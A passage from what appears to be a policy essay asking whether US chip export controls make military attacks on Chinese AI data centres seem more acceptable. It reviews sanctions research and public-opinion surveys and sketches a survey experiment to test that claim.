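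But a common cause remains possible, because a government that behaves aggressively may provoke sanctions from one country and a military response from another. *Sanctioning violence* also measures what states did, and infers from this a change in what they thought permissible. Venteicher tested whether American sanctions changed Washington's relations with countries that were in the same region as the target or had similar human rights records, and found no significant effect. He was testing whether sanctions serve as a warning to other governments, not whether they make attacks seem permissible, so his result doesn't contradict *Sanctioning violence*. But it is a reason not to assume that outsiders pay much attention to sanctions.

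Chip controls also differ from most of the measures in these studies. Lektzian and Sprecher's explanation depends on leaders being embarrassed to drop a demand they have made publicly. An American president who loosens chip controls has no unmet demand to explain, and Trump has loosened them twice without obvious public humiliation.

### What the public thinks

No published survey appears to cover whether people would support an attack on a foreign AI data centre, or whether earlier chip controls would affect their support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports one of the nearest surveys, in which 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, gave their views on six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. Support for these uses was higher among people who thought AI was beneficial and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, among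 those who saw greater risks in it.

That second result slightly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that fear of superintelligence will make sabotage acceptable, because it suggests that people who worry about AI do not necessarily reject military measures. But the respondents were judging whether armies should use AI, not whether armies should bomb the places where companies develop it.

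*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of an AI data centre near them, including 48 per cent who strongly oppose it. Opposition to local construction does not imply support for the US government destroying a data centre in China.

The reaction to Stokes's report is a little more evidence of political attitudes. Almost four years after the first chip controls, headline writers in several countries still treated the idea of bombing Chinese data centres as shocking. If the controls had made such attacks seem normal, the headlines would probably have been calmer. But journalists are not a representative sample of the public, and officials may have changed their views without saying so.

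A survey experiment could test the expectation claim more directly. Researchers would describe the same dangerous Chinese project to everyone but tell only a random half of respondents that the United States had spent years restricting China's access to chips. They could tell some of that half that smugglers had defeated the controls and others that the US government had relaxed them. Since everyone would read about the same threat, any difference in support for an attack would come from what they were told about the controls. If 30 per cent of people supported an attack without hearing about controls, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent. They would also have to survey people in allied countries, since the American public's approval would not show whether Japan or Germany would accept the attack.
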